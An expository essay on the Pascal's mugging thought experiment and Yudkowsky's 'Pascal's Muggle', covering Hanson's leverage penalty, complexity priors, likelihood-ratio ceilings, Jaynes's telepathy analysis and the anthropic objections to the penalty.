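# Pascal's Muggle: Leverage Priors and Evidence They Cannot Accept

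## The mugger's offer and the leverage penalty, 2007 to 2012

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory about tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. A stranger with no credentials promises to save, or threatens to kill, an astronomical number of people, and asks for a few dollars. Almost everyone would refuse. But the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the action with the highest total. By that rule, paying appears to be the right choice, because the stranger can name a number so large that no ordinary doubt offsets it. The thought experiment is named after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet, but every quantity in the mugging is finite.

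The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) put the problem to readers of the blog Overcoming Bias in *Pascal's Mugging*. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson gave one of the best-known answers. He suggested that any claim to decide the fate of a vast number of people, N, should start with a probability of roughly 1/N. This leverage penalty removes the mugger's advantage, but it also raises the worry that an agent who reasons this way could never recognise vast influence, whatever the evidence.

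### Five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

In Yudkowsky's story the stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. For the threat to be real, our world would have to be a computer simulation inside a larger world with immense computing power, and the stranger would have to be in contact with an operator there. The arrows are Knuth's up-arrow notation, a shorthand for repeated operations. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

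- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3)

The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, belongs to a sequence that starts with 3. Each later number is the value of an exponential tower of threes whose height is the previous number. The third number is already 3↑↑↑3, and the mugger's number is at position 3↑↑↑3. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

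The mugger claims that your five dollars will decide the fate of N = 3↑↑↑↑3 people. If this claim has probability p, paying saves p × N lives in expectation. Yudkowsky sets p to a decimal point, followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. If that string has three million zeros, multiplying N by p is the same as dividing N by 3 about 6.3 million times. But N is a power of 3 whose exponent is itself a power tower of unimaginable height, so subtracting 6.3 million from the exponent makes no difference anyone could express. The expected number of lives saved is still roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

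Several commenters objected that the mugger might just as well kill the people because you paid, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky replied that they would have to cancel exactly. Let d be the difference that paying makes to the probability that the N people survive. The expected number of lives saved by paying is then d × N, and even if d is 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, the product is still about 3↑↑↑↑3. (A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.) An agent that calculates its probabilities has no reason to find that d is exactly zero, especially since a threat is at least slight evidence about what the person making it will do. A negative d doesn't help either. The agent would then keep its money, but because of what might happen to 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people, and the same consideration would govern everything else it did. The usual answer to Pascal's original wager fails here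 for the same reason. That answer imagines a rival god for every god and argues that the infinite rewards offset one another, but finite numbers of different sizes leave a remainder.

Yudkowsky framed the puzzle around an AI that computes expected utility literally. Such an AI relies only on the calculation and can't dismiss the mugger as a person would, so someone has to find the error in the calculation.

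### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

One suspect is the probability of H. Bayes' rule governs how a probability should change with evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write E for the evidence. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before the evidence comes in. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Their product is the posterior odds. Because likelihood ratios multiply, evidence is conveniently counted in bits, or powers of two. One bit doubles the odds, ten bits multiply them by 1,024, and twenty bits by 1,048,576.

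*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shows that ordinary experience can easily overcome prior odds of a million to one against a claim. Any exact sequence of heads and tails from 20 coin flips has a prior probability of 1 in 1,048,576, but someone who flips the coin and writes down the results is right to believe that the recorded sequence occurred.

Suppose you misread one flip in a thousand. If the coin really produced the sequence on your paper, the chance that you would have written it down correctly is about 98%. If the coin produced some other sequence, you could have written this one only by misreading a sequence very close to it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 53 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore around 52 million to one, or nearly 26 bits. Twenty of those bits bring the claim to even odds, and the rest raise the odds to about 50 to 1 in favour. Evidence can therefore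 overcome a low prior if its likelihood ratio is large enough, which depends on how often the same evidence would turn up by mistake.

### Why a complexity penalty is too weak

The standard formal way to set the prior for H is a version of Occam's razor in which each hypothesis is treated as a computer program that generates the world it describes. The length in bits of the shortest such program is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, K, and its prior is about 2⁻ᴷ, which halves with every extra bit. Each extra bit also doubles the number of possible programs, so some steep discount of this kind is necessary to keep the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, uses a prior of this type.

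The penalty looks severe enough to deal with a mugger. "I am a Matrix Lord" is a short sentence in English, but a program that simulates the claim has to include the physics of the outer world and the mind of a being who would make such an offer. Yudkowsky compares Thor with Maxwell's equations as explanations of lightning. Thor is quicker to describe to a person but takes far more code to simulate.

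If the mugger offers to save a googol lives and the full hypothesis takes 332 bits, its prior probability is 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the expected number of lives saved is about one. At 400 bits, the expected number falls to roughly 4 × 10⁻²¹, so the offer is worthless.

If the mugger offers a googolplex lives, the hypothesis would have to be about 3.3 googol bits long to cancel that number, which is more than a hundred billion billion times as many bits as there are atoms in the observable universe. The hypothesis is far shorter, because "10 to the power of a googol" takes only a few more symbols to write than "a googol". Raising the offer from a googol lives to a googolplex therefore adds only a handful of bits.

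Later research has shown that very short programs can output such numbers. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) proves that a 49-bit program, written in a minimal language with no built-in arithmetic, outputs a number larger than Graham's number. Graham's number takes 64 rounds of a procedure to produce, and the first round already yields 3↑↑↑↑3. A number larger than the mugger's can therefore carry a penalty of only 2⁻⁴⁹, or about 1 in 563 trillion, and many ordinary coincidences are less likely than that. Small Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed table of rules, can also run for enormous numbers of steps before they halt. The maximum for a machine with five internal states is 47,176,870 steps. *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that the record for six states is more than 2↑↑↑5 steps,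 which exceeds 3↑↑↑3.

A prior could also penalise hypotheses for the memory or running time they need, which would stop the mugger, whose simulations need a great deal of both. Yudkowsky considered this in 2007 and called it a hack. Under such a prior, it would be reasonable to think that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to compute, or that the universe is a coarse simulation of one's own mind with no real quantum physics behind it. Evidence from astronomy and physics indicates that the universe is large and takes a great deal of computation, and the amount of computation alone should not be a reason to doubt that conclusion.

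The problem affects every decision, even without a mugger. As an agent sums over longer and longer hypotheses, the number of people at stake can grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and the expected utility of an action then fails to converge. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that if an agent gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, with a computable lower limit on each, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge only if the function is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes over time.

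Many philosophers know the problem in a milder form. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal values the ten livres inside at one happy day of life. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises him 10¹⁸ happy days. The expected gain is 100 days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

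Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to commit to a probability before he hears the size of the promise. Yudkowsky says he would assign a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸ to a random person being a Matrix Lord, and anyone who agrees can turn down this offer without a new principle. A complexity penalty already gives a hypothesis only 60 bits long a prior below 10⁻¹⁸. Only offers that involve at least two rounds of exponentiation, as a googolplex does, can outweigh this penalty, so refusing them requires something more.

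### Hanson's counting argument

Hanson posted a two-sentence comment in the 2007 thread, and Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* quotes the second half under Hanson's name. Hanson noted that others had talked of giving a low prior to any situation in which many people come to harm. He thought it more likely that such situations are only weakly connected with what a random person "claims to be able to effect". Another commenter, Michael Vassar, added that this was "fairly trivially provable". Yudkowsky had at first read the suggestion as an arbitrary discount on large numbers of victims, but Vassar's remark made him look for a reason behind it. The reason he found was a counting argument that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another's existence, so nearly all of them must be among the controlled.

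Yudkowsky's later, more careful version defines sole responsibility loosely, so that a few people can share it. He traces an event back through a chain of no more than ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for it. He also counts only decisions large enough to settle most of how a person's life goes, so each person's fate is decided at most ten times. From these two limits he concludes that an agent picked at random from everyone in reality has at most a 100/N chance of being solely responsible for the fate of N people.

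The conclusion follows from counting the same links in two ways. Suppose reality contains M people, each linked to everyone who was responsible for their fate. At most 10 × 10 = 100 people are responsible for any one person's fate, so there are at most 100 × M links. Anyone who decides the fate of N people has at least N of these links, so there can be at most 100 × M / N such people. As a fraction of the population, that is 100/N, whatever the size of M. Adding more muggers does not raise this limit, because each additional mugger needs N additional people to threaten.

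The factor of 100 is negligible next to a number like a googolplex, so accounts of the penalty usually give it as 1/N. *Pascal's Mugging*, the reference entry on LessWrong, the site that grew out of these discussions, adds the condition that the N people must have no comparable power over you. This imbalance makes the position rare.

The effect on the mugger's offer is immediate. Combine the two penalties, so that H has a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ × 1/N. The expected number of lives saved by paying is then

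N × 2⁻ᴷ × 1/N = 2⁻ᴷ

and N has gone. For a hypothesis of 400 bits the answer is about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹ of a life, whether the mugger mentions a googol people or 3↑↑↑↑3. A longer description of the number still adds a few bits to K, so a mugger who raises the stakes slightly weakens the offer.

The leverage penalty is an additional assumption that does not follow from the complexity prior. It requires an agent to treat itself, before it looks at any evidence, as a random draw from everyone who exists. The penalty resembles a complexity penalty because picking out one individual from N takes log₂ N bits, and a penalty of log₂ N bits is exactly a factor of 1/N. For a googolplex people this comes to 3.3 googol bits, the amount that was missing before. But a complexity prior does not apply that penalty when a shorter description will do, and "the person the mugger is talking to" is a short description.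 One commenter in the 2007 thread argued this with a version in which the mugger specifies that all the simulated victims will know they are powerless. You can then tell that you are not one of them, but the scenario is still easy to describe, so Solomonoff induction still gives it a probability far greater than 1/N.

The choice of 1/N as the rate at which the prior falls also needs a justification. If the prior falls more slowly than the promised reward rises, a mugger who is refused can always succeed by naming a larger sum. A prior that falls at the same rate or faster prevents this. Gwern prefers the same rate because a steeper prior would treat one request for 20 dollars differently from 2,000 requests for a penny, even when the total promised is the same. But the same rate also has this defect. If it makes every promise worth one dollar in expectation, whatever the amount promised,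 the agent will hand over a penny 2,000 times, expecting a dollar each time, but will refuse to pay 20 dollars at once for the same total. This kind of consistency therefore doesn't single out 1/N. The counting argument gives better support, but it only sets an upper limit. It rules out a prior much above 100/N for a randomly chosen person and leaves open how far below that an agent should go.

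## The 2013 objection: a prior that no evidence can overcome

The leverage penalty leads an agent to refuse a mugger who has done nothing to back up his offer. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky found that the agent would keep refusing no matter what evidence the mugger then showed it. He called such an agent a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, who mostly fail to notice magic.

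### The torn sky and the dark-energy equations

In this version the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. A passer-by puts the chance of having so much influence at about one in a googolplex and declines. The stranger's shabby clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them, and a gap edged with blue fire tears open in the sky. People in the next street scream, so others can see it too. The passer-by sees a figure through the gap, sitting at a console with a green button, and the stranger explains that pressing the button will save everyone.

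The passer-by replies that this is not enough evidence. The stranger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, or to let the passer-by experiment with the program that contains the googolplex people. Neither would be enough, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take something like a googol bits of evidence, more than any human experience can hold. The chance that the passer-by's own neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the whole scene would always be higher than one in a googolplex. The stranger gives up and vanishes with the button.

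The passer-by reacts to the sky and is now willing to believe that the stranger is a Matrix Lord, but still cannot believe the promise. The passer-by therefore concludes with complete confidence that the Matrix Lord is lying. The stranger observes that an AI would act this way if someone had actually programmed it with a leverage penalty.

A few days later the same person is at work in a physics institute when a colleague brings in equations for dark energy, the unexplained cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. The equations are very simple and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. But if they are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. Those people would never exist if the present generation destroyed itself, so people now alive could affect a googolplex others. The prior probability of that is about one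 in a googolplex, so the physicist concludes that the equations must be wrong.

The colleague wonders whether her effects on humanity's chances might cancel out exactly, which would remove her influence and save the equations. The physicist answers that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so one person's share of influence over the future could hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion only reduces it from 10^(10¹⁰⁰) to 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 13), which is too small a change to save the equations.

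This refusal is harder to defend than the one in the alley. A stranger with unknown motives may be lying however great his powers are, so it is prudent to doubt his promises. In the laboratory, nobody has promised anything. The equations are simple and fit the data, and the physicist would accept them at once if dark energy were useless for computation. The physicist rejects them only because of the number of lives that would depend on us, which means an ethical consideration overrules the physical evidence.

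The leverage penalty would also outweigh almost any difference in simplicity. Suppose a rival theory copies the colleague's equations and adds a million bits of arbitrary exceptions, whose only effect is that dark energy can never power a computer. The complexity penalty lowers the rival's prior probability by a factor of 2 to the power of a million, or about 10^301,030, but the leverage penalty lowers the original's by a factor of 10^(10¹⁰⁰). The agent therefore prefers the rival, and astronomical observations can't change that because both theories predict them equally well.

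The agent can accept the equations and reject another step in the reasoning that leads from them to our influence, because the penalty applies to the whole chain. It can decide that humanity is bound to die out, that humanity will survive whatever anyone does, or that its own memories of life on Earth are false. But it has to be certain, at odds of roughly a googolplex to one, that one of these is true, only because the alternative would make it too important. One commenter under the post objected to setting priors this way, arguing that probabilities should change only in response to considerations about how reality might be, and never because a calculation of value has gone wrong.

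### Why the likelihood ratio has a ceiling

Let H be the claim that you are in a position to decide the fate of N people, with prior odds of about 1/N, and let E be the sight of the torn sky. Let q stand for P(E | not-H), the probability of having the same experience if the claim is false, whether through fraud, illusion or a malfunction of the brain. The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) / q. Since P(E | H) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/q, and so

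posterior odds ≤ (1/N) × (1/q) = 1 / (N × q)

If this false-evidence probability is one in a billion, the posterior probability is at most about 10⁹/N. For a googolplex people, that is 10^(9 − 10¹⁰⁰), so seeing the sky torn open raises the exponent by at most about nine from its prior value of −10¹⁰⁰.

The claim that an agent holds the fate of N people can reach even odds only if q, the probability of seeing the evidence when the claim is false, is no larger than 1/N. If q is one in a billion, the agent can come to believe that it holds the fate of up to about a billion people. To believe the same about a googolplex people, it would need an experience that would occur no more than once in a googolplex times if the claim were false.

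The formula can also be read in terms of frequencies, and this reading is the best defence of the Muggle's verdict. If the mugger is telling the truth, at least a googolplex people exist. If one in a billion of them has a false experience of this kind, then a googolplex divided by a billion people have false experiences, and only a handful have a true one. Nearly everyone who sees a torn sky and concludes that a googolplex lives depend on them is therefore mistaken.

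A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* illustrated this with a lottery on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people. A woman named Catherine wins, and an official comes to her door and asks for her identity card. That day, one person in every 3↑↑3, or about 7.6 trillion, is dressing up as a lottery official to steal cards. Pranksters are therefore very rare, but the population is so large that they still vastly outnumber the one real official. Catherine should keep her card, even though she has won. Refusing to hand over the card is right for almost everyone who does it, but it guarantees that the real winner never collects.

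In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes, an influential advocate of Bayesian methods, calls a prior of zero for extrasensory perception "too dogmatic", because no amount of evidence could then change the mind of his imaginary reasoning robot. The passer-by in the alley also compares the leverage prior to a prior of zero, and accepts that no evidence could overcome it. One in a googolplex is not zero, and a being with perfectly reliable senses could overcome such a prior. But for anyone whose q has a fixed lower limit, it works much like a prior of zero.

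### Telepathy and the probability of fraud

Repeated observations usually make q smaller, because independent errors seldom agree. But q can't fall below the probability of a single cause that would produce all the observations, most commonly deception. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the same chapter, Jaynes worked through a real case, the card-guessing trials that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954.

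One person drew a card from a set of five with pictures of animals, and the subject, Gloria Stewart, tried to guess which it was. By chance she should have been right one time in five, or 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, give or take 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 correct guesses, a success rate of 25.36%.

The excess is 25.8 standard deviations, though it looks modest. *miracles and why not to believe them*, a LessWrong post about the same chapter, gives the probability of such a score by luck as 3.15 × 10⁻¹³⁹. Jaynes compares luck with the hypothesis that Stewart has a telepathic ability that makes her right 25.36% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of telepathy is about 10¹³⁶ to one, or about 450 bits of evidence. Jaynes's prior for extrasensory perception was about one in ten billion. If luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, the report should have raised his probability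 of telepathy to 0.999…, with more than a hundred nines.

Jaynes was not persuaded, and he argued that he was reasoning correctly. The calculation leaves out every other way in which such a report could come about. Someone may have made mistakes in the records, Stewart may have used a small mirror, the researchers may have left out her bad days, or they may have invented the results. Jaynes groups all of these under "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. Deception can account for the reported score about as well as telepathy can, and luck is so poor an explanation that it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

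P(telepathy | report) ≈ P(telepathy) / (P(telepathy) + P(deception))

where the probabilities on the right are priors. The ratio of 10¹³⁶ has disappeared.

Suppose a reader gives deception one chance in a thousand before seeing the report, and shares Jaynes's prior for telepathy. After reading it, the reader should give telepathy a probability of about one in ten million and consider deception almost certain. The report makes telepathy only a thousand times more probable, because q can't fall below the one-in-a-thousand chance of deception. At Stewart's rate of success, deception becomes a likelier explanation than luck after about 800 trials. By 2,000 trials the probability of telepathy is close to its maximum, and the other 35,000 trials add almost nothing to it.

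Past that point, a more impressive score only makes the reader surer of deception. Jaynes notes that Laplace had observed the same effect two centuries earlier in people who recite miracles. They weaken the belief they hope to inspire, because their stories make it very probable that they are mistaken or lying. The suspicion was sound in the telepathy trials. Jaynes cites later books by Hansel and Kurtz for further evidence of deception, and *miracles and why not to believe them* states that Soal cheated.

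The passer-by's verdict in the alley has the same form. If H is false, the stranger may still have all the powers he displays but no intention of saving a googolplex people. This hypothesis predicts the torn sky as well as an honest offer does, so each new wonder makes his power more certain without helping to distinguish an honest Matrix Lord from a dishonest one. If the prior for a powerful but dishonest stranger is 10⁻⁴⁰, the likelihood ratio for the honest offer can never exceed 10⁴⁰, however many planets he moves.

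Jaynes's sceptic can still be persuaded, however. The researchers would have to bring the total probability of deception below one in ten billion, which is difficult, though better controls and independent repetition would help. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore. After a fall at Laigle in 1803, the physicist Biot and others could study the fragments, and Laplace changed his mind.

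Jaynes and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Other researchers at first thought it more likely that the two were charlatans than that any method could be so good. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by distributing free programs that doubters could run on data they chose themselves. Such checks work by reducing q, the chance of deception. They may reduce it enough to overcome a prior of one in ten billion, but no check will bring it below one in a googolplex.

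### A century of evidence

Yudkowsky also estimated the most that a person could learn if only sensory errors stood in the way. The eyes send the brain about a hundred megabits a second, which early processing cuts to roughly one megabit. He imagines someone who receives evidence at that lower rate for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. The likelihood ratio then has the following ceiling:

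- A century is about 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so the person receives about 3.16 × 10¹⁵ bits of data.
- Each bit can favour the claim by at most 10¹² to one.
- Together they can favour it by at most 10¹² to the power of 3.16 × 10¹⁵, which is about 10^(4 × 10¹⁶) to one.

Yudkowsky's stated limit is far higher, at 10^(10²⁶) to one "at the absurdly most". Both figures are still far too small, because a googolplex requires an exponent of 10¹⁰⁰. At the rate used in the calculation, the person would need about 2.6 × 10⁸³ centuries of evidence.

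The calculation overstates how strong the evidence can be, because it treats errors as independent. A lifelong hallucination could corrupt every bit at once, so q must be at least the probability of such a hallucination. Yudkowsky expected another problem well before the limit. At such extreme odds, most of the minds with the right experiences might be Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations and have false memories.

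### Could one glance be enough?

A commenter under the post objected that Yudkowsky had confused the amount of data with the strength of the evidence. The commenter wrote that there is "no law of probability theory that forbids you" from assigning a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to the next bit being a zero. If it is a zero, that single bit can establish a hypothesis whose prior was just as low.

The same applies to the torn sky. Suppose an agent is certain that the sky will split if the mugger is honest, and gives it a probability of only 1/N otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then N, so seeing the sky split raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/N to even odds. The commenter conceded that this might be a bad idea for other reasons, and suggested it as an option for anyone who finds the alternatives worse.

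The arithmetic is correct, so a leverage prior and Bayes' rule are not enough to produce a Muggle. But the proposal requires an absurd degree of trust in one's own eyes. Another commenter replied that hallucinating such a scene is not that unlikely, and that the proposal treats the senses as far more reliable than anyone has evidence to believe, just so that a positive result will count. An agent with these probabilities should be willing to bet everything it owns against a penny that it will never see a burning gap in the sky unless a mugger's offer is honest, even though a fever, a drug or a good projector could make it see one.

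A further reply insisted that there is such a law. Even someone who had seen only ones since birth, however long they had lived, would have no right to give a zero a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. This is too strong as a claim about probability theory, whose axioms permit any starting prior, but it is right about agents that learn from experience how reliable their senses are. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next bit will be a zero after n ones in a row. After a century of ones at a megabit a second, that chance is about one in 3 × 10¹⁵.

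Another commenter noticed that the leverage penalty faces the same difficulty. A lifetime of evidence that the world is ordinary can't justify a prior of one in a googolplex, for the same reason that a lifetime of evidence can't overcome it. The number has to come from an argument such as Hanson's, and arguments can be wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, another post from the same community, discusses an argument that put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider destroying the world at 1 in 10²⁰. Anyone who is only 99% sure that the argument is sound can let it lower the probability by at most a factor of a hundred.

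Suppose, then, that Hanson's argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and that in this case only a complexity penalty of 400 bits counts against the mugger. The probability that he is honest is then at least 1% of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²³. About 407 bits of evidence would overcome that, so the agent is no longer a Muggle. But this ordinary doubt about the leverage penalty also brings back the original problem, because 4 × 10⁻¹²³ of a googolplex lives is still an enormous number, and the agent should therefore hand over the five dollars before the mugger has shown it any evidence.

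Yudkowsky kept the penalty because he saw no other good way to make expected utilities converge. This reason comes from decision theory and is not independent evidence that vast influence is rare.

### The assumptions behind the Muggle

Three assumptions together produce a Muggle. The agent's prior for having influence over N people falls as 1/N, however large N becomes. Its false-evidence probability, q, has a lower limit that depends on its senses, its brain and the honesty of others, and this limit does not fall as the claims grow. The agent updates its beliefs only by multiplying a fixed prior by a likelihood ratio. Once N is larger than 1 divided by the lower limit on q, no observation can bring the claim to even odds.

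An agent with a complexity penalty but no 1/N prior can learn that it has vast influence, but it also pays muggers who offer no evidence. Giving up the lower limit on q is much harder, because the agent would have to trust its eyes at odds of a googolplex to one.

A high enough q can produce a Muggle even without an extreme prior. Yudkowsky describes people who start with a one-in-a-million prior that they are in an important position, then dismiss all evidence that they are because a deluded person might have the same evidence. For them q is close to 1, so the likelihood ratio is too, and they can't get even the 20 bits of evidence needed to move from one in a million to even odds.

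Of the three assumptions, the rule for changing beliefs is the easiest to question, and Yudkowsky later questioned it. But an agent that accepts all three may still have reason to pay the mugger. Its decision depends on the probability that the mugger is telling the truth multiplied by the number of lives at stake, and that product can be large even when the agent is almost certain that the mugger is lying.

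## First reply: keep Bayes' rule and pay in proportion to the evidence

*Pascal's Muggle* defends the leverage penalty despite the Muggle problem, in two ways that keep Bayes' rule intact. First, Yudkowsky argues that the penalty does no harm in a universe the size of the one we can see, because ordinary experience is strong enough evidence to overcome it. Second, he argues that although no experience is strong enough for claims about a googolplex lives, the agent may still pay the mugger once the sky has opened, while remaining certain that the mugger is lying.

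### A hundred billion people and 10⁸⁰ centuries of life

Yudkowsky's test case is humanity. The galaxies that our descendants could reach contain roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. He supposes that, if all goes well and there are no aliens, these galaxies could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. He uses the number of atoms as a stand-in and doesn't work out the engineering. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived on Earth, few of them for more than a century. All of the later life depends on them, because none of it will exist if they destroy humanity.

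The leverage penalty makes this position look absurdly unlikely. Hanson's counting argument gave a limit of 10 × 10 / N, in which one of the tens is the number of people who share responsibility. Here that number is 10¹¹, so the limit is

10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

It takes about 226 bits of evidence to bring a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ to even odds. The sight of a torn sky supplies only 30 bits if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of being false. Yet Yudkowsky thinks anyone can get the 226 bits by looking around a room. If we take things at face value, only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ life-centuries include the experience of living on Earth, so having that experience places someone among those few, as long as almost nobody elsewhere has it too.

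The real inhabitants of Earth outnumber the mistaken ones if fewer than 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ later life-centuries, or about one in 10⁶⁹, contain a false experience of living here. A fever can make someone on Earth see a gap in the sky, so that sight is fairly weak evidence. But a person in a distant galaxy would have to hallucinate a whole consistent life on a planet they had never seen. Yudkowsky judges that this would happen too rarely, even in 10⁸⁰ life-centuries, for the false cases to outnumber the real ones.

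Deliberate copies are harder to dismiss, because later civilisations might run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and the people in them would have the same experiences we do. If there were 10²⁰ simulated lives for every original one, your chance of being an original would be about 10⁻²⁰. An original's share of the influence is 10⁸⁰ / 10¹¹ = 10⁶⁹ life-centuries, so your expected share would drop to 10⁴⁹. Yudkowsky accepts that simulations would dilute our influence, though a great deal might remain. He adds that accepting the leverage penalty does not require believing in them.

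Yudkowsky generalizes from this case that a coherent picture of the universe has to imply that your experiences are at least as rare as your leverage is large. You may believe that 10⁸⁰ lives depend on your planet if you also believe that hardly anyone else has experiences like yours. You could believe the same about a googolplex lives only if you thought that just one being in a googolplex sees what you see. Nobody's senses are that reliable, so you have to doubt the mugger's story. The penalty therefore restricts which beliefs you can hold together, and he denies that it amounts to advice to be modest.

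The rule also applies to people who seem important even by Earth's standards. Yudkowsky imagines that 10⁴ people make a major contribution to a project that saves humanity from extinction. The prior probability of being one of them, given that you live on Earth, is 10⁻⁷, which takes 23 bits of evidence to overcome. Believing that you live on Earth at all takes nearly ten times as many bits, so anyone who believes it has already accepted by far the less likely part of the claim.

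However, the calculation assumes the 10⁸⁰ life-centuries. A commenter under the post asked why being on Earth should be enough evidence for the rest of the story, given the Great Filter argument, which infers from the absence of visible aliens that something usually stops civilisations from spreading. Suppose you start with even odds between a future in which humanity fills the galaxies and one in which it soon dies out whatever anybody does. A randomly chosen life-century has a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁹ of falling on early Earth in the first case and is certain to fall there in the second, so finding yourself on early Earth favours extinction by 10⁶⁹ to one.

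Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. It is hard to avoid for an agent that treats itself as a random draw from everyone who exists, as the leverage penalty requires. The agent could favour possible worlds in proportion to their populations, which would restore even odds. But then the mugger's world, with its N people, also gains a factor of N, which cancels the leverage penalty. Looking around the room is good evidence that you live on Earth, but it doesn't show whether the galaxies depend on what happens here. Yudkowsky ended his post worried that his proposal might "imply anything crazy on anthropic problems", problems about what to infer from one's own place in the world, and the worry seems justified.

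### Twenty-four bits from a name

Even so, 226 bits of evidence is easier to get than it sounds, because strong evidence is common. Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Someone who has just heard him say his name would probably bet at 20 to 1 that it matches his driving licence. Hearing him say it has therefore multiplied the odds by 20 million, which is about 24 bits of evidence. A line in an encyclopedia about a country's capital, or the output of a mathematics program, can be just as strong. Ten independent pieces of evidence this strong would overcome a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸.

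Readers of the post objected that a low prior alone does not show how hard a claim is to establish. One said that Xu would have aroused suspicion if he had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. The same reader quoted the philosopher William MacAskill, who distinguishes claims that are merely unlikely from claims that are "fishy". A shuffled pack of cards can come out in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so any particular order has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, the same as the prior in the Earth calculation, yet we believe the order we see. But if the cards come out perfectly sorted by suit and rank, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce the sorted order as any other, but the explanation that nobody shuffled the cards predicts it well and is not wildly improbable.

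MacAskill was discussing the claim, which he considers fishy, that we live at an extremely special time. A good rival explanation limits the likelihood ratio, as deception did in the telepathy trials. Marcello Herreshoff gave the example of forged documents. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect copy of someone's licence, no amount of looking at licences can make you more than 99.9% sure who you are talking to. He suggested that strong evidence more often makes an improbable claim worth considering than makes a plausible one nearly certain.

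### The Muggle who explains the evidence away

Suspicion of this kind can also go too far, as with the Muggle who has a one-in-a-million prior and dismisses every sign of being in an important position as possible delusion. Yudkowsky points out that by the same reasoning the Muggle should doubt that they live on Earth, since real inhabitants of Earth are so much rarer and more privileged.

Suppose one person in a million is in such a position and one in a thousand wrongly believes it. Being convinced of your own importance then raises the probability that you are right from one in a million to about one in a thousand, so the sceptic is still right to doubt you. But if you then pass an independent test that only one deluded person in 10,000 would pass, such as a prediction that comes true, the odds are about 10 to 1 in your favour. This kind of Muggle never reaches those odds, because they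 assume without checking that a deluded person would pass every test as easily as a genuine one.

The tests do have to be independent. Xu suggested that an ambitious trader needs only modest evidence, at 200 to 1, to be half sure of being in the most successful 1%. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that a year of excellent returns does not provide that evidence. Markets stay in one pattern for long periods, so a strategy can do well for a year and then perform no better than average. Twelve good months may all result from the same piece of luck.

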